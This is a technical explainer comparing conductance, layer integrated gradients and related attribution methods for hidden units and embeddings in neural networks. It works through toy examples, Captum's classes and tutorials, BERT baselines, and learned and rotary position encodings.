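Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, and the output $F = h_1 h_2$. The baseline input is 0 and the actual input is 1, so both hidden units and the output go from 0 to 1. The output's slope is $h_2$ with respect to $h_1$ and $h_1$ with respect to $h_2$.

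For conductance, the input moves and the hidden units follow the curve $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = x^2$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{1} = \int_0^1 x^2 \cdot 1\, dx = \tfrac13, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{2} = \int_0^1 x \cdot 2x\, dx = \tfrac23 .$$

For layer IG, both units move together along the line $h_1 = h_2 = t$:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_1 = 1\cdot\int_0^1 t\, dt = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{LIG}_2 = 1\cdot\int_0^1 t\, dt = \tfrac12 .$$

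IG-inputs, an approximation from circuits research, averages the gradient along the input path and multiplies the average by the unit's total change. It gives $\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \tfrac13$ to $h_1$ and $\int_0^1 x\,dx = \tfrac12$ to $h_2$. Gradient times activation, another approximation, uses only the endpoint, where both slopes and both activations are 1, so it gives 1 to each unit.

| Method | Score of $h_1$ | Score of $h_2$ | Sum |
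|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Layer IG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only conductance and layer IG add up to the output's change of 1, and they divide it differently. Conductance gives $h_2$ the larger share because $h_2$ does most of its growing late, when $h_1$ is already large and the output is most sensitive to $h_2$. Layer IG doesn't depend on this timing. It gives the two units equal shares because the output is symmetric in them and both change by the same total amount.

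### When the two methods agree

Conductance and layer IG give the same scores whenever the hidden activations move along a straight segment as the input changes, even if their speed varies. If both hidden units were $x^2$, they would speed up but stay on the line $h_1 = h_2$, so both methods would give each unit one half. IG-inputs would give each unit only one third, because its scores depend on speed.

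The path is straight if the lower part of the network only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. A transformer's attention, normalisation and feed-forward nonlinearities bend it, so agreement generally ends within the first layer.

The methods also agree for any path if the output is a sum of separate functions of the units, $G = \sum_j g_j(h_j)$. Each unit's score is then $g_j(h_j) - g_j(h'_j)$. The methods can therefore differ only if the path is curved and the units interact in the output, as they do in a product.

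Layer IG depends on the lower layers only through the two endpoints, $h'$ and $h$. Two lower networks that produce the same endpoints therefore get identical scores, even if their activations take very different routes in between. Conductance accounts for the route, but it samples $G$ only along that route. The same hidden state and later layers can therefore give different conductance scores if different lower layers or a different baseline input change the route.

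Conductance and layer IG differ most clearly when a unit ends where it started. With $h_1 = 4x(1-x)$, $h_2 = x$ and the output $h_1 h_2$, conductance gives $-\tfrac23$ to $h_1$ and $+\tfrac23$ to $h_2$, as calculated earlier. Layer IG gives zero to both units because $h_1$ stays at zero along the straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness guarantees a sensible result for a lone changed feature only if no feature reverses direction along the path. A straight line always meets this condition, but the path the hidden units follow as the input moves may not.

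### The case for a straight line

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in its post *Interpretability* that the path should be a straight line because most hidden layers have no natural set of axes. If the baseline activation is zero and the axes are rotated so that the actual activation vector lies along one of them, the researchers require the coordinate on that axis to receive the whole score, since all the other coordinates are zero at both ends of the path. The straight line meets this requirement because it never leaves the axis, whereas a path that bends away can give a score to the other coordinates. Their proof sketch covers paths on which no coordinate reverses direction.

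The rotation requirement conflicts with partition consistency, which Dhamdhere and colleagues used to argue for conductance. Conductance violates the rotation requirement in the example with $4x(1-x)$, where the total movement lies along $h_2$ alone but $h_1$ still gets $-\tfrac23$. Layer IG violates partition consistency in their example with $\sqrt{h_1}\,h_2$, where $h_1$ gets one third instead of the required one half. Partition consistency ties hidden scores to the inputs that caused them, while the rotation requirement concerns only the hidden layer and what comes after it. The argument from rotation is better for the residual stream, which has no special axes, than for feed-forward neurons, whose nonlinearity fixes the axes.

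Readers of the post raised more basic objections. One doubted that attribution needs completeness and saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline. The reply was that scores without a fixed total hardly count as attributions. Another reader asked why not reset each unit to the baseline, which takes one forward pass per unit. Apollo Research answered that one forward pass is enough to test a single connection, but testing every connection between two layers of $d$ features takes about $d^2$ forward passes, while integrated gradients takes a number of backward passes proportional to $d$.

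The post leaves the choice of baseline open. A researcher could set $h'$ to zero or to the layer's average activation instead of computing it from a baseline input. But a layer's average activation usually differs from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average, so the scores no longer sum to the same total at every layer. Computing $h' = H(x')$ from the same baseline input $x'$ at every layer avoids this inconsistency.

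### Activations that the model would never produce

In the worked example, $h_2 = h_1^2$ for every input. The midpoint of the layer IG path is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which no input can produce, because $h_1 = 0.5$ requires $x = 0.5$, and then $h_2 = 0.25$. Nor can any input produce the other points on the straight-line path, except its two endpoints. The gradients that layer IG averages therefore describe how the later layers respond to activations that the earlier layers never produce.

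Conductance avoids this because every hidden state on its path is the lower layers' actual output for some interpolated input. In a language model, however, the interpolated inputs are mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any text, so the network would not normally produce these hidden states.

The distance between the endpoints also affects how many interpolation steps are needed. In circuit research, the baseline is often a sentence that differs from the actual input by a single word. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) suggest in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that a few steps may be enough because the activations for two such inputs are probably close together, unlike those for a photograph and a black image.

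A zero baseline placed directly on the activations can fail badly. Consider the last residual stream of a Llama model, just before the final RMSNorm. Because RMSNorm removes the effect of scaling, $G(\alpha h) = G(h)$ for any positive $\alpha$, and the gradient at $\alpha h$ is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $h$. With $m$ evenly spaced points, $\alpha = \tfrac1m, \tfrac2m, \dots, 1$, each coordinate's score is

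$$h_j\,\frac{\partial G(h)}{\partial h_j}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m\right).$$

The factor in brackets is 2.9 for 10 points, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The scores grow with the number of points, while their sum stays at zero. The scores converge only when the points are dense enough to reach the tiny region near zero where scaling does matter. Until then, they are gradient times activation on a different scale, so the integration adds no information. A baseline from another sentence avoids the problem because the stream's direction changes along the line as well as its length.

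### IG-inputs

Circuit researchers usually work with pairs of inputs. Hanna and colleagues use, for example, "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which call for a plural and a singular verb. Activation patching tests a component by running the model on one sentence and inserting the component's activation from the other. Hanna and colleagues wanted to score the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections, and patching each one requires a separate run. A single gradient can approximate the effects of all these patches at once, but the approximation fails under saturation.

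They solved this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two sentences' embeddings. Averaging also lets them use the KL divergence between the patched model's output distribution and the normal one as the target. A single gradient taken at the actual input wouldn't work for this target, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when the model runs unpatched on that input, so the gradient is zero for every component.

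The original formula multiplies the change in one component's output by the average gradient at the input of another. Adding up all the connections that leave a component gives a score for the component itself. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the method for a single unit and call it IG-inputs. With $x^{(k)} = x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')$, it is

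$$\mathrm{IGinp}_j(x) = \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial h_j}.$$

In their appendix comparing the methods, Arora and colleagues omit the factor $1/n$ that turns this sum into an average. Hanna and colleagues include it. Their formula subtracts in the opposite order, baseline minus actual, but they take the gradient of a loss equal to minus the task metric, so the two minus signs cancel.

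IG-inputs is internal influence multiplied by the unit's total change. The multiplication corrects the sign error that internal influence makes for a unit that equals $-x$. It does not restore completeness, because the method averages the gradient and the unit's speed separately before multiplying them. The difference from conductance is

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j} - \mathrm{IGinp}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_j}\left(\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha} - \big(h_j(x) - h_j(x')\big)\right) d\alpha,$$

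which is the covariance, along the path, between the output's sensitivity to the unit and the unit's speed. In the worked example $h_1$ moves at a constant speed, so its IG-inputs score matches its conductance. For $h_2$ the sensitivity is $x$ and the speed is $2x$. They rise together, with a covariance of $\tfrac16$, and this is exactly what the total of $\tfrac56$ lacks.

Arora and colleagues judge IG-inputs a reasonable approximation to conductance if the unit's step size is fairly constant. They consider conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients to internal components, and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. (Their appendix also shows how easily the two are confused. One line of its derivation of conductance writes the unit's activation as if it moved in a straight line, which, read literally, gives IG-inputs. The sum in the next line is correct.)

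The error can be large when a unit's activation reverses direction along the path. For $h_1 = 4x(1-x)$ and $h_2 = x$, IG-inputs gives 0 and $\tfrac23$, although the output is the same at both ends of the path. The total score is therefore a poor check on whether enough steps were used, since a gap between it and the change in output may come from the approximation itself.

### IG-activations

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) interpolates the activations instead of the embeddings. Its units are mostly features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct counts as one more unit, so the features and this error together reproduce the original activation.

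Arora and colleagues call this approach IG-activations. To state it precisely, let $S$ be the group of units that move together, and let $\mathrm{do}(h_S = z)$ mean that the model runs on the actual input $x$ while the researcher sets the units in $S$ to $z$. For a unit $j$ in $S$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IGact}_j(x) = (h_j - h'_j)\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_S = h'_S + \tfrac{k}{n}(h_S - h'_S))\big)}{\partial h_j}.$$

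The appendix of Arora and colleagues omits $1/n$ here too, although their main text includes it. The preprint describing the method, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), also omits this factor, but the conference version includes it. Omitting it makes every score $n$ times too large. The ranking of units stays the same, but the scores no longer add up to a change in the output, and a fixed cut-off would include many more units in a circuit.

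Marks and colleagues use ten steps and report the effect of switching from the actual activation to the other sentence's activation. Layer IG measures the change in the opposite direction, so their scores have the opposite sign. Their ten points include the other sentence's activation but not the actual one. With so few points, the choice of endpoint affects the scores. In the worked example, where the exact value is 0.5, their choice would give each unit a score of magnitude 0.45, while ten points that include the actual activation but not the baseline would give 0.55.

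### One unit or a whole layer at a time

The choice of $S$ changes what IG-activations measures. If $S$ is a whole layer that forms a full cut, the method is layer IG. If $S$ contains only unit $j$, every other unit in the layer keeps its actual value. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives, for a continuous path,

$$\mathrm{IGact}_j(x) = F(x) - F\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_j = h'_j)\big),$$

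the exact effect of resetting that one unit. In the worked example, resetting either unit to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each unit scores 1 and the total is 2. Moving both units together gives each one half.

Marks and colleagues write their formula for one node, and Arora and colleagues' main-text formula is also for moving a single unit. But moving units one by one would defeat the method's purpose as a shortcut, because resetting the unit and running one forward pass gives the exact answer without gradients. Marks and colleagues' description of the computation also suggests that they move nodes in groups. They state that it can run in parallel for any number of nodes that do not depend on each other, and that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. If each feature had its own runs, the computation would also grow with the number of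 features.

Hanna and colleagues also describe Marks and colleagues as going through the network one sublayer at a time (the embeddings, each attention block, each feed-forward block and each point in the residual stream) and making a full set of runs for each. The method is therefore best understood as layer IG applied to each sublayer separately. With ten steps, a model with 32 layers and three such sublayers in each would need 960 runs, not counting the embeddings, while IG-inputs would need ten.

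Sublayers can't all be interpolated at once without changing later units twice, once through their own interpolation and once through changes in the units that feed them. Hanna and colleagues found that AutoCircuit, a library for finding circuits, does interpolate all components together, so it computes its scores along another path.

Moving a whole sublayer at once gives well-defined scores, but they are not strictly estimates of single-unit effects. Marks and colleagues define their target as the effect of replacing one node. If units in the same sublayer interact, the joint path divides their shared effect among them, as it divides the product in the worked example. Using more steps makes the integral more accurate but does not bring the scores closer to the single-unit effects.

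If the sublayer is not a full cut, its scores also depend on the activations that bypass it. Suppose that $h_1$ in the worked example is a skip connection and the chosen layer contains only $h_2$. The score of $h_2$ is 1 if $h_1$ is held at its actual value of 1, and 0 if $h_1$ is held at its baseline value of 0. Conductance gives $\tfrac23$, because the skip connection changes along with the input. IG-activations holds $h_1$ at its actual value, so its scores for a sublayer add up to the effect of resetting that sublayer to its baseline while the input stays the same.

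### The Captum classes

Captum, the attribution library for PyTorch, has separate classes for layers and single neurons. The layer classes, documented in *Layer Attribution*, return one score for each unit in a hidden layer. To explain a single neuron, the classes in *Neuron Attribution* score each input feature for that neuron.

| Class | What the scores measure | What moves in a straight line | Result in the worked example |
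|---|---|---|---|
| LayerIntegratedGradients | Each unit's share of the model's output | The layer's activations | 1/2 for $h_1$, 1/2 for $h_2$ |
| LayerConductance | Each unit's total conductance | The input | 1/3 for $h_1$, 2/3 for $h_2$ |
| InternalInfluence | The output's average sensitivity to each unit | The input | 1/3 for $h_1$, 1/2 for $h_2$ |
| NeuronConductance, for $h_2$ | Each input's share of the neuron's conductance | The input | 2/3 for $x$ |
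| NeuronIntegratedGradients, for $h_2$ | Each input's share of the neuron's activation | The input | 1 for $x$ |

NeuronIntegratedGradients explains what activated a chosen neuron. It treats the neuron as the network's output, so it does not use the model's final prediction and the user does not specify a target class. NeuronConductance also accounts for the neuron's effect on the prediction through the later layers. If a word strongly activates a neuron that has no effect on the prediction, NeuronIntegratedGradients gives the word a large score and NeuronConductance gives it zero. NeuronConductance can explain only one neuron at a time because it needs a gradient with respect to that neuron, whereas NeuronIntegratedGradients can explain a sum of several.

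The layer classes can score either the input or the output of a module, and the user has to choose a module that matches the question. In a transformer, the output of a complete layer is a full cut, unlike the output of its feed-forward module. LayerIntegratedGradients also accepts a list of layers, as long as none of them feeds into another.

#### Integer token ids

A language model receives text as integers that index rows of an embedding table. Ordinary integrated gradients can't interpolate between these integers, because a point halfway between token 200 and token 301 has no row in the table. If the user chooses the embedding layer, LayerIntegratedGradients looks up the vectors for the actual and baseline tokens and interpolates between those vectors. Captum's sentiment tutorial uses the class this way. With the plain IntegratedGradients class, the user would first have to compute the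 embeddings and replace the model's embedding layer with a wrapper.

LayerConductance, by contrast, can't take token ids as input, because the Captum source code interpolates the inputs themselves, which would turn the ids into fractions. The user has to supply embeddings instead. The code then computes the step-by-step sum for total conductance, taking each gradient at the start of the step.

#### The convergence delta

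Both LayerIntegratedGradients and LayerConductance can return a convergence delta for each example. This is the total of the scores minus the change in the output:

$$\delta = \sum_j a_j - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big).$$

In the worked example, computing conductance with ten equal steps and the gradient at the start of each step gives 0.285 and 0.615. The total is 0.9, so the delta is $-0.1$. With 100 steps, the total is 0.99 and the delta is $-0.01$. A delta that shrinks as the number of steps grows shows that the remaining error is numerical.

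A delta means little unless it is compared with the change in the output. The sentiment tutorial applies the method to a convolutional network, using 500 steps and a baseline of padding tokens, and gets deltas from about 0.00005 to 0.0007 for six short reviews. The tutorial prints these beside predicted probabilities, but the deltas are on the scale of the network's raw output, because the scores explain that output before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. For display, the tutorial then divides the word scores by their norm. This preserves their signs and proportions, but the displayed scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

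At a layer that is not a full cut, the delta also reflects the attribution that bypasses the layer, because Captum always compares the layer's total attribution with the full change in the model's output. The neuron classes can't return a delta, but for NeuronIntegratedGradients the user can compare the total attribution with the change in the neuron's activation.

### One name for several methods

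The term "Neuron Integrated Gradients" has two unrelated meanings. Shrikumar and colleagues used it in 2018 for their fast method of computing total conductance, which attributes the model's output to its hidden neurons. Captum's NeuronIntegratedGradients class instead attributes a hidden neuron's activation to the model's inputs. Captum's LayerConductance class matches the 2018 method.

The name "Integrated Gradients" is also ambiguous when applied to hidden units. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses it for IG-inputs, which blends the inputs, averages the gradient at each component and multiplies that average by the component's total change. The main text of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses it for IG-activations. Captum's description of InternalInfluence compares the method to integrated gradients with the layer as input, but InternalInfluence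 follows the input path and does not multiply by the unit's change. To identify a method, a reader needs to know what moves in a straight line, which units move together and whether the change in activation multiplies each gradient or only their average.

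## Word, position and segment embeddings

BERT gives its first layer one vector per token, but it builds that vector from three. The word embedding identifies the token, the position embedding marks its place in the sequence, and the segment embedding marks which of two texts it belongs to, such as a question or the passage that contains the answer. BERT adds the three vectors and normalises the sum. For the token at place $i$,

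$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{w}_i + \mathbf{p}_i + \mathbf{s}_i, \qquad \mathbf{z}_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{u}_i).$$

A researcher can score the word embeddings alone, each of the three embeddings separately, their sum $\mathbf{u}_i$, or the embedding module's output $\mathbf{z}_i$. These choices can give the same token different scores, even with the same model and target output.

### Moving the vectors together or one at a time

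Suppose all three vectors move from their baselines to their actual values at the same rate. Because $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a plain sum, a small change in coordinate $c$ of any of the three affects the output exactly as the same change in coordinate $c$ of $\mathbf{u}_i$ does. All three therefore share one average gradient, $\bar g_{ic}$, and their scores add up:

$$(w_{ic} - w'_{ic})\,\bar g_{ic} + (p_{ic} - p'_{ic})\,\bar g_{ic} + (s_{ic} - s'_{ic})\,\bar g_{ic} = (u_{ic} - u'_{ic})\,\bar g_{ic}.$$

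The right-hand side is the integrated-gradients score of the sum. The equality holds for every coordinate of every token and for any number of steps, as long as the calculation uses the same interpolation points throughout.

It can fail if each vector moves while the others stay fixed. For example, suppose a token has a single coordinate, with a word value of 1, a position value of 1 and no segment value. Without normalisation, the output is $F = u^2$, where $u$ is the sum of these values. When the word and position values both go from a baseline of 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 4.

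| What moves | Word score | Position score | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both together | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One at a time, the other at its actual value | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One at a time, the other at its baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The word first, then the position | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The differences come from the cross term $2wp$ in $(w + p)^2 = w^2 + 2wp + p^2$, which equals 2 here and depends on both the word and the position. Moving both together splits the term equally between them, while the one-at-a-time calculations count it twice or not at all. Moving the word first and the position second gives the right total but assigns the whole cross term to the position. Reversing the order would assign it to the word.

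### Measuring after the normalisation

LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the coordinates, which depends on the word, position and segment vectors together, so $\mathbf{z}_i$ has no separate word part or position part to score.

The normalisation also bends the path. Before LayerNorm applies its learned scale and shift, all normalised vectors have almost the same length, so $\mathbf{z}_i$ follows an arc on a sphere as $\mathbf{u}_i$ moves in a straight line. Layer IG at the module's output instead follows the straight chord between the ends of the arc. The vectors between the ends of this chord are shorter than any that LayerNorm produces. If the two end vectors are at right angles, the midpoint has 71 percent of their length.

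Conductance integrates along the arc. LayerNorm treats each token separately, so $\mathbf{z}_i$ depends on $\mathbf{u}_i$ and on no other token. Partition consistency therefore applies, and the conductances of the coordinates of $\mathbf{z}_i$ add up to exactly the score that integrated gradients gives $\mathbf{u}_i$. Layer IG at $\mathbf{z}$ guarantees only the total over all tokens, so applying it after the normalisation can shift scores from one token to another without changing their sum.

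### The baselines in Captum's tutorials

Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* applies layer IG to a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The question is "What is important to us?", and the model selects the answer "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds" from a one-sentence passage. The model gives every token one logit for being the start of the answer and another for being the end. The attribution target is either the highest start logit or the highest end logit. The code recomputes this maximum at every point on the path, so the token with the highest logit near the baseline may differ from the one at the actual input.

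The tutorial first scores the output of the whole embedding module. Its baseline replaces the words with padding tokens but keeps the classification token, the two separators, and the actual position and segment ids. The three special tokens have the same $\mathbf{z}_i$ at both ends of the path, so their scores are exactly zero however much the model uses them. The question words "what" and "important" stand out in the scores for the start of the answer, and "kinds" stands out in the scores for its end.

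The second calculation scores the word, segment and position embeddings as three layers that vary together. Its baseline uses the same padding tokens and sets every position id and segment id to zero. An id of zero still selects a learned vector, not a vector of zeros. Position id 0 selects the vector for the first position in a sequence, so the baseline gives all 26 tokens that same position vector.

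At this baseline, the 23 padding tokens enter the model with identical vectors. BERT gets information about order only from these vectors, so the tokens also leave the model with identical vectors and identical logits. The baseline therefore comes close to the complete absence of signal that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, but no such sequence occurs in BERT's training.

Any part that equals its baseline scores exactly zero, because the factor in front of the integral is zero. In this calculation that applies to

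- the word scores of the three special tokens,
- the position score of the classification token, which is in first place anyway, and
- the segment scores of all tokens with segment id 0, which include every question word.

The tutorial's commentary describes the segment embeddings as focusing more on the passage than the word embeddings do. The baseline makes this result inevitable, because question words can't receive a segment score. Every passage token's segment vector changes by the same amount, from the segment 0 vector to the segment 1 vector, so differences between the passage tokens' segment scores come only from the gradients.

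The code also misplaces the boundary between the segments by one token. It uses the number of question tokens, 6, as the index of the first separator, which is at index 7. The separator therefore gets segment id 1 instead of the usual 0. It ranks third among the segment scores for the end of the answer, but would score exactly zero with the usual id.

The code divides each list of scores by that list's own norm, so the printed word and position scores cannot be compared with each other. For the end of the answer, "kinds" has the highest word score, 0.49, and the highest position score, 0.85, but this does not show that its position contributed more than its identity. The segment column lists the right tokens but mistakenly prints the word scores beside them.

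The tutorials also compute conductance for BERT's layers, and the treatment of embeddings differs there too. Part 1 computes the finished vectors $\mathbf{z}_i$ and passes them to the model through an argument meant for word embeddings. BERT then adds position and segment vectors a second time and normalises again, so the conductance scores are computed on a distorted input. In Part 2, Captum avoids this problem by passing only the word embeddings. Part 2 also defines zero baselines for positions and segments, but its helper function ignores them, so only the word embeddings change between the baseline and the input.

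### Two reports of scores that do not match

Lightrun's *Relationship between LayerIntegratedGradients & configure_interpretable_embedding_layer* reproduces a 2020 GitHub discussion about the same example. A user obtained a score of 0.3861 for "What" from the whole embedding module, but 0.02, −0.01 and 0.07 from its word, segment and position embeddings, which add up to only 0.08. The Captum maintainer NarineK pointed to the LayerNorm and dropout applied after the three embeddings are summed, and suggested scoring the input of LayerNorm instead.

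The tutorial runs the model in evaluation mode, which switches dropout off, so dropout can't explain the gap. LayerNorm can change the score of a single token, as shown above, but two other differences in the tutorial's method would prevent the numbers from adding up even without LayerNorm.

One reason the displayed word and position scores do not add up to the displayed combined score is that each list is divided by its own norm. Suppose two tokens have word scores of 0.3 and 0.4 and position scores of 0.6 and −0.8. Their raw combined scores are the exact sums, 0.9 and −0.4. After the division, the first token has a word score of 0.6 and a position score of 0.6, which sum to 1.2, but its combined score is 0.91.

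The two calculations also use different baselines. The whole-module baseline keeps the actual positions and segments, whereas the three-way baseline resets them to zero, so the two sets of scores account for different changes in the output.

The user was working with an older version of the tutorial. In another discussion that Lightrun copied, NarineK wrote in January 2021 that the separate scores relied on an older wrapper function, and that scoring several layers at once might replace it. The older code may be why the user got a segment score of −0.01 for a question word, which the present code would set to exactly zero.

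NarineK's suggestion solves only the LayerNorm part of the problem. To make the scores add up, a user has to score the input to LayerNorm, use the same baselines for words, positions and segments in both calculations, and compare the scores before normalizing them.

The second report, in Lightrun's *Why choose model.embeddings over model.embeddings.word_embeddings*, is that the scores of certain words changed considerably when the user switched from the whole module to the word embeddings. If only the token ids differ between baseline and input, both calculations start and end at the same model outputs, so their scores have the same total. The differences in individual words' scores then come from the path, which is a straight line between embeddings before LayerNorm for the word embeddings and after LayerNorm for the whole module.

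The same user got "nan" (not a number) for every position and segment score. The user later traced the odd results to DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that doesn't accept position or segment ids as inputs. With DistilBERT, the positions are the same in the baseline and actual runs, so every position score is zero, and dividing a list of zeros by its norm gives "nan". The user solved the problem by supplying several inputs at once, as the three-way calculation does.

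Captum's convergence delta can also mislead a user who supplies baselines for words, positions and segments but selects only the word-embedding layer. Captum's code computes the gradients with the actual positions and segments, but the delta compares the total attribution with the change in output from a baseline run in which the positions and segments are also reset. In the example with $F = u^2$, the word scores 3 and the full change is 4, so the delta is −1 however many steps the user takes.

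### Keeping positions or resetting them

The baseline for positions and segments determines what the token scores explain.

| What moves | Position and segment baseline | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | Actual values | What these words contributed, compared with padding in the same places |
| Output of the embedding module | Actual values | The same change in output, divided along a path that is straight after LayerNorm |
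| All three embeddings together | Zero ids | How the change from a text without content or order divides among word identity, place and segment |
| Position embeddings | Position ids of zero, with actual words and segments | What word order contributed, given these words |

A baseline that keeps the actual positions is the natural choice when the aim is to find the important words. *BiPETE* (2025) uses one for a transformer that predicts alcohol and substance use disorder from health records. The baseline retains the embeddings that mark each visit and how many days ago it took place, to keep token scores consistent across records of different lengths. However, timing then gets no score of its own, so if a diagnosis matters mainly because it is recent, the whole contribution goes to the diagnosis.

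The words still need a baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four options for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT: the zero vector, the padding token, the mask token and the average input embedding. Like Captum's tutorials, it keeps the special tokens in the baseline so that they score zero.

There is a good argument for using the mask token as the baseline in models that learn by filling in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position. In such a model, a mask means that the position holds no information, so it removes the word but keeps its place. The argument covers only the start and end of the path, because training includes whole tokens and masks but no blends of the two. It is also weaker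 for BERT, whose training masks at most about 15 percent of the tokens at a time.

If the user sets no baseline, Captum uses zero for every input. For BERT, this is the padding token, which has id 0, as a reply on GitHub notes. The default would also replace the special tokens, which the tutorials deliberately keep. In GPT-2's vocabulary, id 0 is the exclamation mark, so the default compares the text with a sequence of exclamation marks.

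A position score measures the effect of changing the position vector from its baseline to its actual value while all the other vectors change too. It does not predict what would happen if the token moved elsewhere. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of moving a token by reordering the sequence. It scores each token at every possible place, averaging over the orders of the other tokens and over which of them are present. The average of a token's scores across places measures its value, and the slope of a line fitted to those scores measures its sensitivity to position.

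The paper's toy example is a sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, and gloves count only in matching pairs. The original order is worth zero, and ordinary Shapley values, which keep the order fixed, give every item zero. Under the new definition, a hat's score rises from 0 in first place to 1.5 in last place, while the bag's falls from 4.5 to 0. The paper's discussion at one point gives the hats a negative slope, which contradicts its definition. The method shows the effect of position more directly than a position-embedding score does, but it requires running the model on many reordered sequences, some of which make no sense as text.

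### Decoder models with learned positions

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each word embedding and has no segment embeddings. It normalises the input of each block instead of the sum itself, so $\mathbf{w}_i + \mathbf{p}_i$ enters the residual stream unchanged. The additive split is therefore exact at the start of the stream, where layer IG follows the same straight path as integrated gradients on the two embeddings.

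For such a model, a "zero-embedding baseline" can mean that only the word vectors are zero or that the position vectors are zero too. The widely used Hugging Face implementation adds the position vectors after the user supplies word embeddings, so setting the word embeddings to zero leaves the position vectors in place. The resulting scores are relative to zero word vectors at the same positions. If the position vectors also start at zero, each token's score includes the contribution of its position.

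In decoders, a token's position affects its score. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window across eight texts, so that the same words passed through every position in the window. They computed conductance at each layer of four models, two with learned position vectors (GPT-2 and GPT-Neo) and two with rotary encoding (Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B). In the early layers, the last two positions already received about 30 to 40 percent of the total score, compared with 20 percent for an even spread. The pattern across positions stayed almost the same between texts and when the researchers scrambled the words, with correlations above 0.99 in both cases.

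The pattern therefore depends much more on the model and the method than on the content of the text. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of the position vectors, because the mask that hides later tokens also makes positions unequal. Rahimi and colleagues also didn't vary the position baseline, and they describe their starting point only as a zero embedding. Their results therefore show that a token's position affects its score, but not how much a different baseline would change the scores.

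Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution methods favour particular words or positions. They compared two transformers, first on artificial data and then on detecting causal relations in natural text. Models with a high lexical bias had a low position bias, and vice versa. An attribution method's position bias therefore depends on the model, so users cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every model's scores.

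### Rotary encoding

Llama models have no position vector to score at the embedding layer. They use rotary encoding, which turns each query and key inside every attention block by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the comparison between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ is

$$(R_i\,\mathbf{q}_i)\cdot(R_j\,\mathbf{k}_j) = \mathbf{q}_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\,\mathbf{k}_j),$$

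which depends on the positions only through the distance $j - i$. When integrated gradients interpolates the embeddings, these rotations stay the same at every point of the path. They influence the gradients, and therefore the token scores, but get no score of their own. Scores for a Llama model thus always explain the words at their actual places, like the first two rows of the table above.

A user could try to score the position numbers, since the rotation angle changes smoothly with position. Fractional positions are possible in principle. *How far apart does a model think its tokens are* describes small rotary models that learn how far each token should advance the position counter, instead of always advancing it by one. An ordinary model, however, has been trained only on whole-number positions. The integral would also need very many points, because the fastest rotation turns by one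 radian per position, and moving a token from position 0 to position 1,000 takes it through about 159 full turns.

Rotary encoding poses a deeper problem for such scores. Let token $i$ have position number $m_i$, and let every token start at the same number $c$. The distance between two tokens along the path is $\alpha(m_i - m_j)$, which doesn't depend on $c$, so the average gradients $\bar g_i$ don't depend on it either. Shifting all tokens equally never changes the output, which means that these gradients add up to zero. The score of token $i$ is

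$$(m_i - c)\,\bar g_i .$$

Changing $c$ redistributes the total effect of the distances among the tokens but leaves the total the same. With two tokens at positions 0 and 1, a baseline of $c = 0$ assigns the entire position effect to the second token, and $c = 1$ assigns it to the first. Nothing in the model favours either choice, so the division among tokens is arbitrary.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) attribute relevance to positions using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output backwards through the network by fixed rules. For learned position vectors, they divide each coordinate's relevance between word and position in proportion to the two values, as integrated gradients does if both vectors start at zero. They prove that leaving out the position share breaks conservation, the LRP counterpart of completeness. For rotary models, they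 give the rotation at each position half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, separately in every layer.

They tested the scores by masking tokens in order of relevance, and compared the results with those from AttnLRP, an existing method that gives positions no relevance. The table shows one of these tests, on a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

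| Relevance used | Area under the activation curve (higher is better) | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 |
| Positions only | 0.771 | 6.792 |
| Words and positions | 0.796 | 6.521 |
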